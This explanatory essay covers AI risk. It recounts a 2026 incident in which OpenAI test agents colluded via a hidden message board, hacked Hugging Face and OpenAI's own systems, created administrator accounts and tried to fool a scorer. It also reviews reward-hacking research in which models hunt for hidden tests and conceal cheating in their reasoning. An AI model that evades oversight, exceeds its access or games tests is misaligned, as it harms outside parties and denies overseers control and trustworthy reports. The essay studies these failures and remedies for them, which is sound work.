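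International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge directed the project towards a promising approach, after which Claude made advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. In the note quoted by Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Nestor Guillen, another mathematician quoted in the Gulf News article, said that the exchanges Alpöge described showed AI working "more like a tool", which describes the beginning of the project better than the end. James Maynard, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, noted that no human yet fully understands the proof.

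This is good news for oversight, within limits, because fairly simple programs took a day to check the work of a system that had found something no person could. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean's checker follows exact rules, but AI models are statistical. So the checker is unlikely to share Claude's flaws, whereas a similar AI model might. But the method worked because people could write down exactly what they wanted proved, which nobody can do for a sound economic policy or a trustworthy AI system.

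Christiano thinks research on machine learning, the field behind modern AI, could see a similar surge, though he accepts that this research is messier and depends more on computing power. He also expects large parts of AI development to become "extremely hard" for people to follow, so they would need AI systems to review other AI systems' work.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can now use, and a more capable research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The company ran tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent is given a flaw in a program and must use it to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards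 to measure the models' full capabilities. It intended to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet.

The test's designers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which the flaw did not allow a break-in. While looking for ways to cheat, agents that got stuck found that they could leave messages for one another in an internal service.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what happened next. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, and one came from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on the hosting site Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent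 firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the hardest 22%.

Accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to steal the solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning, concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. But they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and fail them for getting the answer in the wrong way, so they spent most of their effort on trying to fool it.

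Hundreds of agents broke into another company's systems to get around a check they thought the scorer used. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never put such a check in place, and the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they already had.

The agents' organisation was more impressive than their judgement. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents passed on parts of their assignments, and they agreed on words for telling each other to wait or stop. Some risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments so that the rest could learn from the results. Together they reached milestones that, according to Wijk and colleagues, none could have reached alone.

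The agents' cooperation bears on Katja Grace's objection that an AI system could surpass any single person without surpassing people working in groups. Within days, these agents shared knowledge and divided up work, although nobody had asked them to do so for this test. OpenAI does train its agents to communicate for ordinary purposes, so the ability did not arise by accident. A few days of work towards one narrow goal is still far less than running a company or an economy requires.

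The attack is also evidence of skill at hacking. The agents found flaws that nobody had reported, ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI compares their behaviour with that of organised human attackers, and calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. Nobody has asked human hackers to attempt the same break-in under the same conditions, so we can't tell from the incident how far ahead of people the agents were. Their clearest advantages were numbers, speed and persistence, but they could also be clumsy. In an earlier round of tests, agents used the internal service so heavily that it crashed, which led OpenAI to discover that they had taken control of it.

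### Who noticed, and what stopped it

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. Most of the dates below come from its own report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training start leaving notes for one another |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; around this time an OpenAI team sees signs of both activities |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff on duty decide the test can continue |
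| 5 July | After the crash, OpenAI takes the affected service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI points to unusual activity in its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible |

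Hugging Face's security team detected and contained the intrusion, as SC Media's *Dead drops in public* (2026) reports. OpenAI did not know that it was involved. On 17 July it wrote to Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was safe. Three days later, its staff found Hugging Face passwords and similar credentials among files that agents had left behind, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials in response to the attack, which is how OpenAI learned that it was responsible, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). This was nine days after the first break-in.

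It isn't clear how much Hugging Face's defences did to stop the attack. Activity fell after many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why so many ended at once. If the runs had reached a time limit, the attack stopped partly by luck.

The alert on 19 July also led to the discovery that agents had broken into OpenAI's own systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they could read 956 stored secrets, including the credentials of a security monitoring tool. That same day, a different model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator privileges, so ending a run had not undone what it had achieved.

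On 20 July, OpenAI stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and cut off the agents' network access. Three days later, staff reported that they had shut down all work with that family of research models, but on 29 July OpenAI found and shut down one more version.

OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time during the two months. It had much of the information it needed, but the people responsible for detecting and handling incidents didn't understand what the message board meant. The agents did not take over, since people could stop them and eventually did, but the agents acted without effective oversight for more than a week.

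### Asking one AI system about another

The investigation itself is an example of work in which AI systems are far ahead of people but still not good enough. The records of the agents' work were so long that reading them by hand in the time available would have been "completely infeasible", according to the report, as quoted in Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). The investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, but they found these agents often unreliable.

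They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They didn't notice it lying, but weren't confident that they would have. Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, but doubts that future investigators will be able to say the same. Mathematicians had a separate, trustworthy checker for the Riemann proof, but there is no comparable way to check an explanation of why 700 agents acted as they did.

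OpenAI decided which dates the investigators could study and could remove confidential details from their report. The investigators took no payment apart from the credits, and say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They admit they kept in mind that a report could discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. A comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong calls the terms "extremely restrictive" and asks for the kind of access that US air accident investigators have. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents. The break-in is well established because Hugging Face published its own account, but the evidence about the agents' motives comes mainly from records that OpenAI supplied.

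### Similar cases elsewhere

In late July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three organisations during tests, and Meta described a similar case in early August (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). METR had already published a list of 44 incidents in May. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that they included agents escaping from test environments, inventing results or trying to cover their tracks.

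So the problem is not limited to OpenAI. Its frequency is unknown, because there is no count of the tasks that went as intended to compare with the 44 listed incidents. In OpenAI's tests, the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents. The proportion was much higher among those that found the message board. By the afternoon of 11 July, the vast majority of the agents then using it had joined the attack. At least one refused after reasoning that the activity was malicious.

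### A partial takeover or a badly designed test?

Christiano thinks the attack followed most of the course an attempted takeover would. In its introduction to his lectures, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours says the two main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, goes further in some respects. Writing in a personal capacity, she said that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her Planned Obsolescence post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. The percentage conveys her alarm but is hard to interpret, since nobody has a scale for how close an incident is to a takeover. A full takeover would also require AIs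 to want power and to keep it against people who know they are under attack, which may be much harder than what the agents did in July.

OpenAI presents the attack as an "outlier scenario". It says three things had to coincide: impossible tasks, models that would keep trying for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their work. The company had also removed protections that its public products have. A late-July account in Fortune (2026) was milder still. It suggested that the agents might not have regarded their actions as cheating, and quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

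Carreira's remark fits what the agents took. According to the account in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they reached was five datasets that appear to relate to the tests. The suggestion that the agents didn't know they were cheating is less well supported. In the records that investigators read in August, some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. The limited damage did not reassure Bruce Schneier, a security expert, who thinks the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

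The best evidence for OpenAI's view is an experiment it ran afterwards. When OpenAI gave the models the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, their tendency to break into surrounding systems during the test could fall more than a hundredfold. This suggests that the July setting was unusually dangerous. But if one agent in 30 would otherwise attack, one in 3,000 still would after a hundredfold drop, or about seven among 20,000. Even a few could matter, because in July a single agent set up the message board that 1,200 came to use.

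"Outlier" is also a poor description because agents at OpenAI got around restrictions in May, June and July, in training as well as in tests. This may be partly because training had encouraged them. Axios reports that OpenAI found agents had sometimes received rewards after using methods it had not intended. One agent was supposed to recreate a program, but it broke in to copy the original and got the reward. Developers can search for such faults and correct them, which is reason for some optimism, but better-designed tests alone would not remove behavior that training had produced.

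Both sides accept that the agents had a narrow goal, but they disagree about what more capable agents with the same fault would do if people stood in their way. The July attack provides little evidence about that. Nobody at OpenAI tried to stop the agents during the attack, because nobody there knew about it. The agents thought the obstacle they faced was an automatic scorer, and they put most of their effort into deceiving it. Their lack of hostility towards humans is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it first appears.

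The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 independent experts advised on, had taken a wider view and been more cautious. It found early signs of some relevant abilities, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. Veiga quotes its description of the risk's likelihood, nature and timing as "unusually ambiguous". The report came out before the summer's incidents. By September, Veiga reports, Amodei was warning that without more work on safeguards, AI agents acting together could be capable of seizing control of the internet within six to twelve months. But the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted by Common Dreams, sees no risk that superintelligence is coming and thinks the danger lies with the people who control the technology.

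### Companies could still stop

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack, and of models derived from it. It had already locked away the stored numbers that make up the research models. In August it was still holding back some other work and had delayed the release of its next major model, Astra. In September it again paused training and testing of its most capable models, and Anthropic later postponed the training of its next flagship. So in late 2026, developers could still switch off or withhold a model when they chose to.

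These were relatively easy cases. The research model was a prototype with no customers, so stopping it interrupted research but did not disrupt any hospital, bank or government office. Stopping it also did not solve the underlying problem. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported on 1 September that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments, and that researchers did not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents.

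Christiano proposes that companies stop sooner, pausing further work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft (summarised in Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Otherwise, he argues, a rival could steal the technology and leave them unable to slow down.

Companies may also see the danger and keep developing AI anyway. In November, after the Riemann proof was announced, Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself without limits, and urged the industry to act differently. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, agreed with most of the warning but noted that Wang had not said Meta would slow down.

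## When does stronger optimisation serve people, and when does it defeat their purpose?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to satisfy an automatic scorer, which OpenAI used to measure their hacking skill. Satisfying the scorer was a proxy goal, a measurable target that developers give a system in place of what people want. Schools use exam results in the same way, and hospitals use waiting times. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Overoptimisation means pursuing a proxy goal so hard that what people want gets worse.

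A stronger optimiser can do more good and more harm. If the true value of possible plans follows a bell curve, the best of ten plans is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above average and the worst about 1.5 below. Among a million plans, the best and worst are each about 4.9 from average. A system that can search a million plans can therefore find much better plans, and much worse ones, than a system limited to ten. Whether it picks a good or bad one depends on how well the proxy goal it optimises tracks true value.

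### Selecting for value and for error

In the simplest model, the proxy score of a plan is its true value plus an error:

proxy score = true value + error

Picking the plan with the highest score selects partly for true value and partly for lucky errors in the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the average split when value and error are independent and both follow bell curves. True value's share of the winner's score equals the variance of value divided by the combined variance of value and error. If the two vary equally, half of the winner's score is true value, on average.

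| Plans to choose from | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

The proxy exaggerates the benefit, but harder selection still helps.

This changes if very large errors are more common. Suppose errors ten times as large are only a hundred times rarer. The largest error is then about 30 among a thousand plans and about 1,000 among a million, while true values still lie between roughly −5 and 5. The plan chosen from a million is almost always the one with the largest error, whatever its true value, so on average it is no better than a plan picked at random. Choosing from a thousand plans gains only about 0.1 on average. Choosing from ten gains more, because such a small group seldom contains a huge error.

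Errors are heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if errors are independent of true value and have thin enough tails, true value rises without limit as selection gets stronger, provided true value has no upper limit. They also proved that if errors have much heavier tails than true value, the gain from selection shrinks to nothing.

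*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which overoptimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also describes a benign case, in which true value has a heavier tail than the error and optimisation remains useful. Venture capital might be an example, since a few investments pay so well that even a noisy way of choosing companies can find them.

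When a proxy's errors are related to true value, knowing how heavy their tails are isn't enough to predict the effect of stronger optimisation. It also matters where the errors occur. Kwa and colleagues consider a judge who rates very good and very bad answers accurately but makes large errors about middling ones. The highest scores then go to middling answers that the judge overrates, so harder selection passes over the best answers even though the errors have thin tails. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) gives an example in which the lighter of two heavy-tailed errors makes true value fall faster.

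### Goals that leave something out

A proxy can also fail without any random error, because it omits things that people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several attributes of the world and a robot whose goal includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on shared resources, so beyond some point the robot can raise one only by lowering another. The robot gets no credit for the attributes its goal omits, so it has a reason to lower them as far as it can to raise the others.

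Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content, and the well-being of the community. Users' attention is limited, which the model represents by requiring that the squares of the four quantities add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. With invented starting values, and assuming that no quantity can fall below zero, the site might develop like this:

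| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy works well, because the site has too little revenue and engagement, and losing some diversity does little harm. After the midpoint, the loss of diversity does more harm than the extra revenue and engagement do good. The proxy score keeps rising, so a developer who looked only at that score would think the site was still improving.

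In this example the loss stops when diversity and well-being reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any fixed, incomplete goal eventually leaves the person worse off than any level one chooses, if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This tends to be true when having more of something brings less and less benefit or requires giving up more and more of everything else. Second, at least one attribute the goal omits must be able to fall low enough to do that much damage.

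The theorem concerns a robot that pursues a fixed goal to the limit of what is possible. Far from that limit, a system could increase both revenue and well-being, as better technology often does. So the theorem gives little reason to expect harm from modest optimisation, but more reason to worry about a system that can use every resource within reach.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion for goals that reward outcomes regardless of how a system achieves them. In their model, a system that acts at random is useless but harmless, and disaster comes from competence. They imagine a coding agent that maintains a power grid's software and whose goal is to have few outages and pass periodic safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them. It then alters the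 simulator so the software still passes. An incompetent agent would struggle to get even one change accepted.

They also prove a lower limit on how much information about people's preferences a goal must contain to be safe. This limit is roughly the information needed to identify one acceptable outcome, multiplied by the number of fallback outcomes needed in case the first choices are unattainable. For the coding agent, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the goal might need millions or billions of fallbacks.

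That estimate seems too pessimistic. Describing one exact outcome may take terabytes, but if one outcome in a million is acceptable, picking out an acceptable one takes only about 20 bits. The main theorem also assumes that a system can't infer anything about one outcome from whether another is good. An extension allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, but none between groups. People generalise much more widely, and AI systems trained on human writing probably do too. The theorem shows how a capable system could cause a catastrophe with a goal that was harmless in a weaker system, but it doesn't show how much information a real goal would need.

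### The 2022 experiment

Measuring overoptimisation is expensive, because someone has to keep judging what people really want. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, avoided this cost by using a large AI model in place of people. Developers commonly train chatbots with a reward model, which learns from comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Here, a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) supplied the comparisons, and smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from them. The researchers then optimised a chatbot's answers against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

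One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The researchers measured how far this moved the chatbot from its original behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n sampling, it equals

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

If d is the square root of this figure, the gold score followed the formula

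R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α reflects how much the proxy helps at first, and β how quickly overoptimisation sets in. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives:

| d | KL | Answers to choose from (n) | Bits of selection (log₂ n) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 2.7 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 148 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 14.4 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 24.5 | 0 |

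In this example, true reward peaks when the answer with the highest proxy score is chosen from about 148. When it is chosen from 24 million, all the improvement is gone, although the proxy score would still be rising. Losing the improvement takes far more answers than reaching the peak, so a developer would have plenty of room to stop in time if the decline were visible.

The researchers chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. That makes the formula more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards, though 24 million is far beyond anything they tested. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results. Reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model towards behaviour that scores well, produced a similar rise and fall but followed a slightly different formula.

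When Gao and colleagues replaced the chatbot with one five times as large, the larger model gained less from optimisation because its answers were better to begin with. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same, so the more capable model did not overoptimise more. The test covered only two sizes, and neither model could deliberately manipulate the proxy. The researchers warned that their trends might break down once models could do that, as the agents in July 2026 tried to do.

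It is unclear why the gold score fell at all. Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models and found mostly thin-tailed scores, which suggests that the errors were thin-tailed too. If such errors were also independent of quality, true value should have kept rising. The researchers suspect that error and quality are related, so that answers with large errors tend to have features people dislike. Excessive length is a likely example, because a proxy may learn that longer answers are usually better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

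Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found much the same rise and fall in methods that train a chatbot directly on comparisons. Correcting for response length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which models were trained for legal reasoning with a proxy that rewarded surface features of their answers. During training, the proxy score rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while a score for correctness stayed near zero. This resembles El-Mhamdi and Hoang's weak form, since the extra optimisation was wasted but did no measurable harm.

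### What current models do with a flawed test

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, without doing the task as intended. It is easy to study in programming tasks, because a program either passes its tests or fails them, and researchers can see what the model tried.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading models difficult programming problems in an environment that contained no answers. Nearly every model looked for them anyway. The models searched the project's history for the official fix, then inspected the underlying storage, then searched the computer for a newer copy of the program or the hidden tests. Like the agents in July, they did this mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that models learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak answers, and that it is not a sign of intelligence.

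Two related models provide some support for this view. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), DeepSeek-R1-Zero exploited flaws in 13.9% of cases, the highest rate of any model tested. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, compares this with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which developers trained with reinforcement learning to make R1-Zero. A single pair cannot establish the cause, but these two models have much more in common than models from different companies.

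The same benchmark gives no sign that ability alone leads to cheating. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks without any exploits, while the older GPT-4o completed 79.5% and exploited flaws in 0.9%. *EvalSafetyGap* draws no general conclusion about the effect of model size from such comparisons because the models differ in too many other ways. A clean result on one benchmark also offers limited reassurance, since other Anthropic models have hacked into outside organisations during tests.

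Telling models not to cheat helps only partly. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that four fairly small models, trained on programming tasks with exploitable flaws, all learned to exploit them. Prohibitions delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it. The models' written reasoning often concealed the cheating, so a supervisor who read only the reasoning could miss a hack that was obvious in the code. One model recognised a trick as reward hacking, then described its own use of it as preventing reward hacking.

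Some researchers think training doesn't fully explain the problem. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested leading models in simple grid worlds, where they scored well on the visible goal and poorly on a hidden safety goal. The models had not been trained on these tasks, so the paper treats the failure as a structural result of capable models optimising proxies. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the models may have learned the behaviour in earlier training on other tasks. And when a system isn't told about a goal, its failure to pursue that goal may show only that the instructions were incomplete.

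The more hopeful reading of these results is that developers can reduce reward hacking by repairing training environments. But they would have to keep repairing them as models improved, because a more capable model can find flaws that earlier models missed.

### Stopping before the peak

The most direct remedy is to optimise less. A developer can choose from a hundred answers instead of a million, end training early, or penalise a model for moving far from its original behaviour. In a result they call "Goldilocks' Law", Marklund and colleagues prove that even a goal containing very little information about people's preferences can produce better results than acting at random, if the system optimises for it weakly enough. They prove only that a suitable goal and amount of optimisation exist, and the developer must still find them.

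Another method, quantilisation, chooses at random among the top 1% of the plans that ordinary behaviour would produce, instead of taking the single best. This makes no plan more than 100 times as likely as it is under ordinary behaviour. If ordinary behaviour would cause a disaster once in a million cases, this system causes one at most once in 10,000. A system that always takes the highest-scoring plan has no such limit, because a disastrous plan may score highest.

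The drawback is that the system can't do much better than a lucky ordinary attempt. Marklund and colleagues note that superintelligence is promising because it could do things people don't know how to do, such as curing a disease nobody understands. If no plan from ordinary behaviour contains the cure, the safest 1% rule will never select one that does.

A penalty on KL divergence is less restrictive but can barely penalise rare, extreme behaviour. Suppose one answer in a trillion has a fault that earns a score of a million. A model that learns to give such answers once in every 100,000 attempts raises its average score by 10 but its KL by only about 0.00015, compared with 4 for choosing the best of 148 answers. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, a model can raise its average score without limit in this way while its KL shrinks towards zero and its answers become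 no more useful. They found no such opportunity in the reward model they searched. Using the best exploit they found 1% of the time would have raised KL by more than 13 and the average score by less than 0.03. In an experiment by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked no better than stopping training early.

Developers could instead cap the score, so that no single fault can raise it much. This removes the heavy tail, but it can also remove important information. A capped reward would give an AI system trading shares no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

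### Revising the goal as the system works

People rarely have to choose one goal for all time. In the website example, a designer who checked at the midpoint could stop there and keep a total of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regularly updating the goal can guarantee improvement if each new goal includes the attributes that people currently care about most. The guarantee also requires that the system wastes no resources, leaves people free to change its goal, and changes the world slowly enough for them to react. If the system might waste resources, switching it off immediately gives the best protection against the worst case.

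Another option is to forbid the system from changing anything its goal leaves out. In their model, combining this rule with regular updates leads to the best possible outcome. In practice, the system would have to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down. A strict version would also block useful work, since nearly any large project changes something its instructions don't mention.

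The condition about speed could also hold a system back. If people need a week to judge each change, a system that could make a thousand changes a week has to spend nearly all its time waiting. Developers can make each change larger, but then more can go wrong before anyone checks.

Leaving the system uncertain about its goal might reduce the checking needed. A system that treats its instructions as incomplete has a reason to ask before doing something drastic, and sometimes to let people switch it off. The off-switch game is a formal model of this incentive. A developer can also build uncertainty into the scoring by training several reward models and counting only the lowest score each answer receives, so that a bad answer scores well only if every model overrates it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, note that such cautious methods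 can reduce overoptimisation. But a good answer of an unfamiliar kind may also get a low score from at least one model, so the method tends to favour conventional answers. It also fails if all the reward models share a flaw.

### Paying for better feedback

Better feedback would let developers optimise harder without giving up the benefits, but it gets expensive. Aouad and colleagues repeated the 2022 experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the largest attainable improvement grows roughly as

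√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. Extra optimisation beyond about log M brings no further benefit and risks overoptimisation. In terms of best-of-n sampling, ten times as many comparisons would justify choosing from at most about ten times as many answers.

Improvement comes very slowly as comparisons are added. If it were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, doubling it would mean raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, from a thousand to a trillion. The exact formula is uncertain, because plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, though the square root did better with larger ones. An AI model again stood in for the people, so the experiment leaves out cases in which human judges are mistaken about what they want.

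Choosing comparisons well may therefore matter more than collecting many of them. Gao and colleagues calculated that collecting fresh feedback in several rounds should help, because each new proxy is trained on the kind of answers the model has begun to give. Under their assumptions, each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount to the final true score, up to some limit.

Developers can also repair known weaknesses. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs of answers, each with one good answer and one written to exploit the scoring. All eight models had some severe blind spots. The researchers then edited the part of each model that produces the final score, making it less sensitive to features linked with the exploits. The edit needed only a few examples and no retraining, and it made the models more robust without harming their general ability. As with KataGo's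 defences, an edit based on known exploits may not stop new ones.

Developers need not limit optimisation at all when an exact check covers the whole goal, as it did for the Riemann Hypothesis. In most projects, such checks cover only part of the goal. A company can test whether a program gives the right output and how fast it runs, but may have no test for whether its staff can understand and maintain the code. The harder an AI system optimises for passing the tests, the more likely it is to sacrifice qualities the tests don't measure.

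## Would a more intelligent system also have better aims?

The remedies for a badly chosen proxy goal assume that an AI system will pursue whatever goal it ends up with. People would not need to choose that goal carefully if a capable enough system would notice that its goal was poor and adopt a better one. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named the opposing view the orthogonality thesis. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, which is a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph, on which a point can have any pair of values.

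### Possible or likely?

In its weak form, the thesis is only that such minds are possible. The standard example is a brilliant AI that wants nothing but paperclips. Armstrong defends roughly this weak form in *General Purpose Intelligence*. In its strong form, the thesis is that training does not make good aims more likely, so you can't infer anything about what a system wants from how intelligent it is. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky uses "strong" for a claim between these two, that a mind with a strange goal need not be twisted, inefficient or unusually complicated.

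People often treat support for the weak form of the orthogonality thesis as support for the strong form. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the usual arguments support only the weak form. In a small poll by its author, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have little or no relationship, but in a reworded poll, 10 of 13 chose an option about possibility.

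The argument for fearing a takeover depends on a claim between the weak and strong forms. The weak form isn't enough, because it shows only that a mind with bad aims is possible, not that anyone is likely to build one. The strong form claims more than the argument requires. If training gave good aims to nine in ten superintelligent systems, and each case were independent, there would still be a 65% chance that at least one of ten such systems had bad aims. The fear can therefore be justified even if superintelligent systems usually have good aims, and people could count on intelligence to take care of morality only if exceptions were extremely rare.

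The thesis supports a different hope, that developers can deliberately build a system with good aims. Yudkowsky points out that if almost any goal can go with high intelligence, a kind one can too.

The forum post suggests several reasons why AI systems might tend to have better aims. Nearly all developers want systems that are compatible with people, so if these are not much harder to build than the alternatives, most systems will be compatible. A system also might not be able to model social behaviour well without acquiring some genuine sense of social responsibility. Nobody knows how likely either possibility is, and arguments about which minds are possible can't settle the question.

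### Why a brilliant mind might want something pointless

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A search for the best plan can serve any goal. Yudkowsky illustrates this by imagining aliens who pay people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. They would still remember to eat, and would do scientific research if it led to more paperclips. A system that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason the same way, so having that goal would not make it less intelligent.

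It would also have a reason to keep the goal. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he foresees the deaths and does not want them now. Likewise, a system whose goal is to make paperclips would judge a change of goal by how many paperclips would result, and would usually reject it.

There are exceptions. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines that a more powerful AI system that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the paperclip maker. It promises to maintain a mountain of paperclips if the paperclip maker adopts its goal, and to destroy every paperclip it finds otherwise. The paperclip maker agrees because changing its goal will lead to more paperclips than keeping it.

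The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a system could learn every moral truth and remain unmoved, which would support Bostrom's argument. The argument could also hold if moral beliefs did create desires, as long as a mind could have some other desire strong enough to override them. Bostrom admits a few limits. For example, a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

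Bostrom also wrote that simple goals, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build into an AI system than human-like values. The forum post notes that this is itself a claim that intelligence combines more easily with some goals than with others. Bostrom's claim looks weaker than it did in 2012, because language models absorb a good deal of human morality from their training text.

### One word, two meanings

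Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control is about general intelligence, which covers the whole range of human thought and more. The claim that any intelligence can go with any goal holds for instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching a given goal. People can ask whether a goal is worth having, so a mind that surpassed people at everything should be able to do this too.

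Müller and Cannon give the example of a vastly improved Go program. Writers on AI risk suppose that it might realise it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. To reach such conclusions, it has to reason about more than the game. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why it would do that but never conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go.

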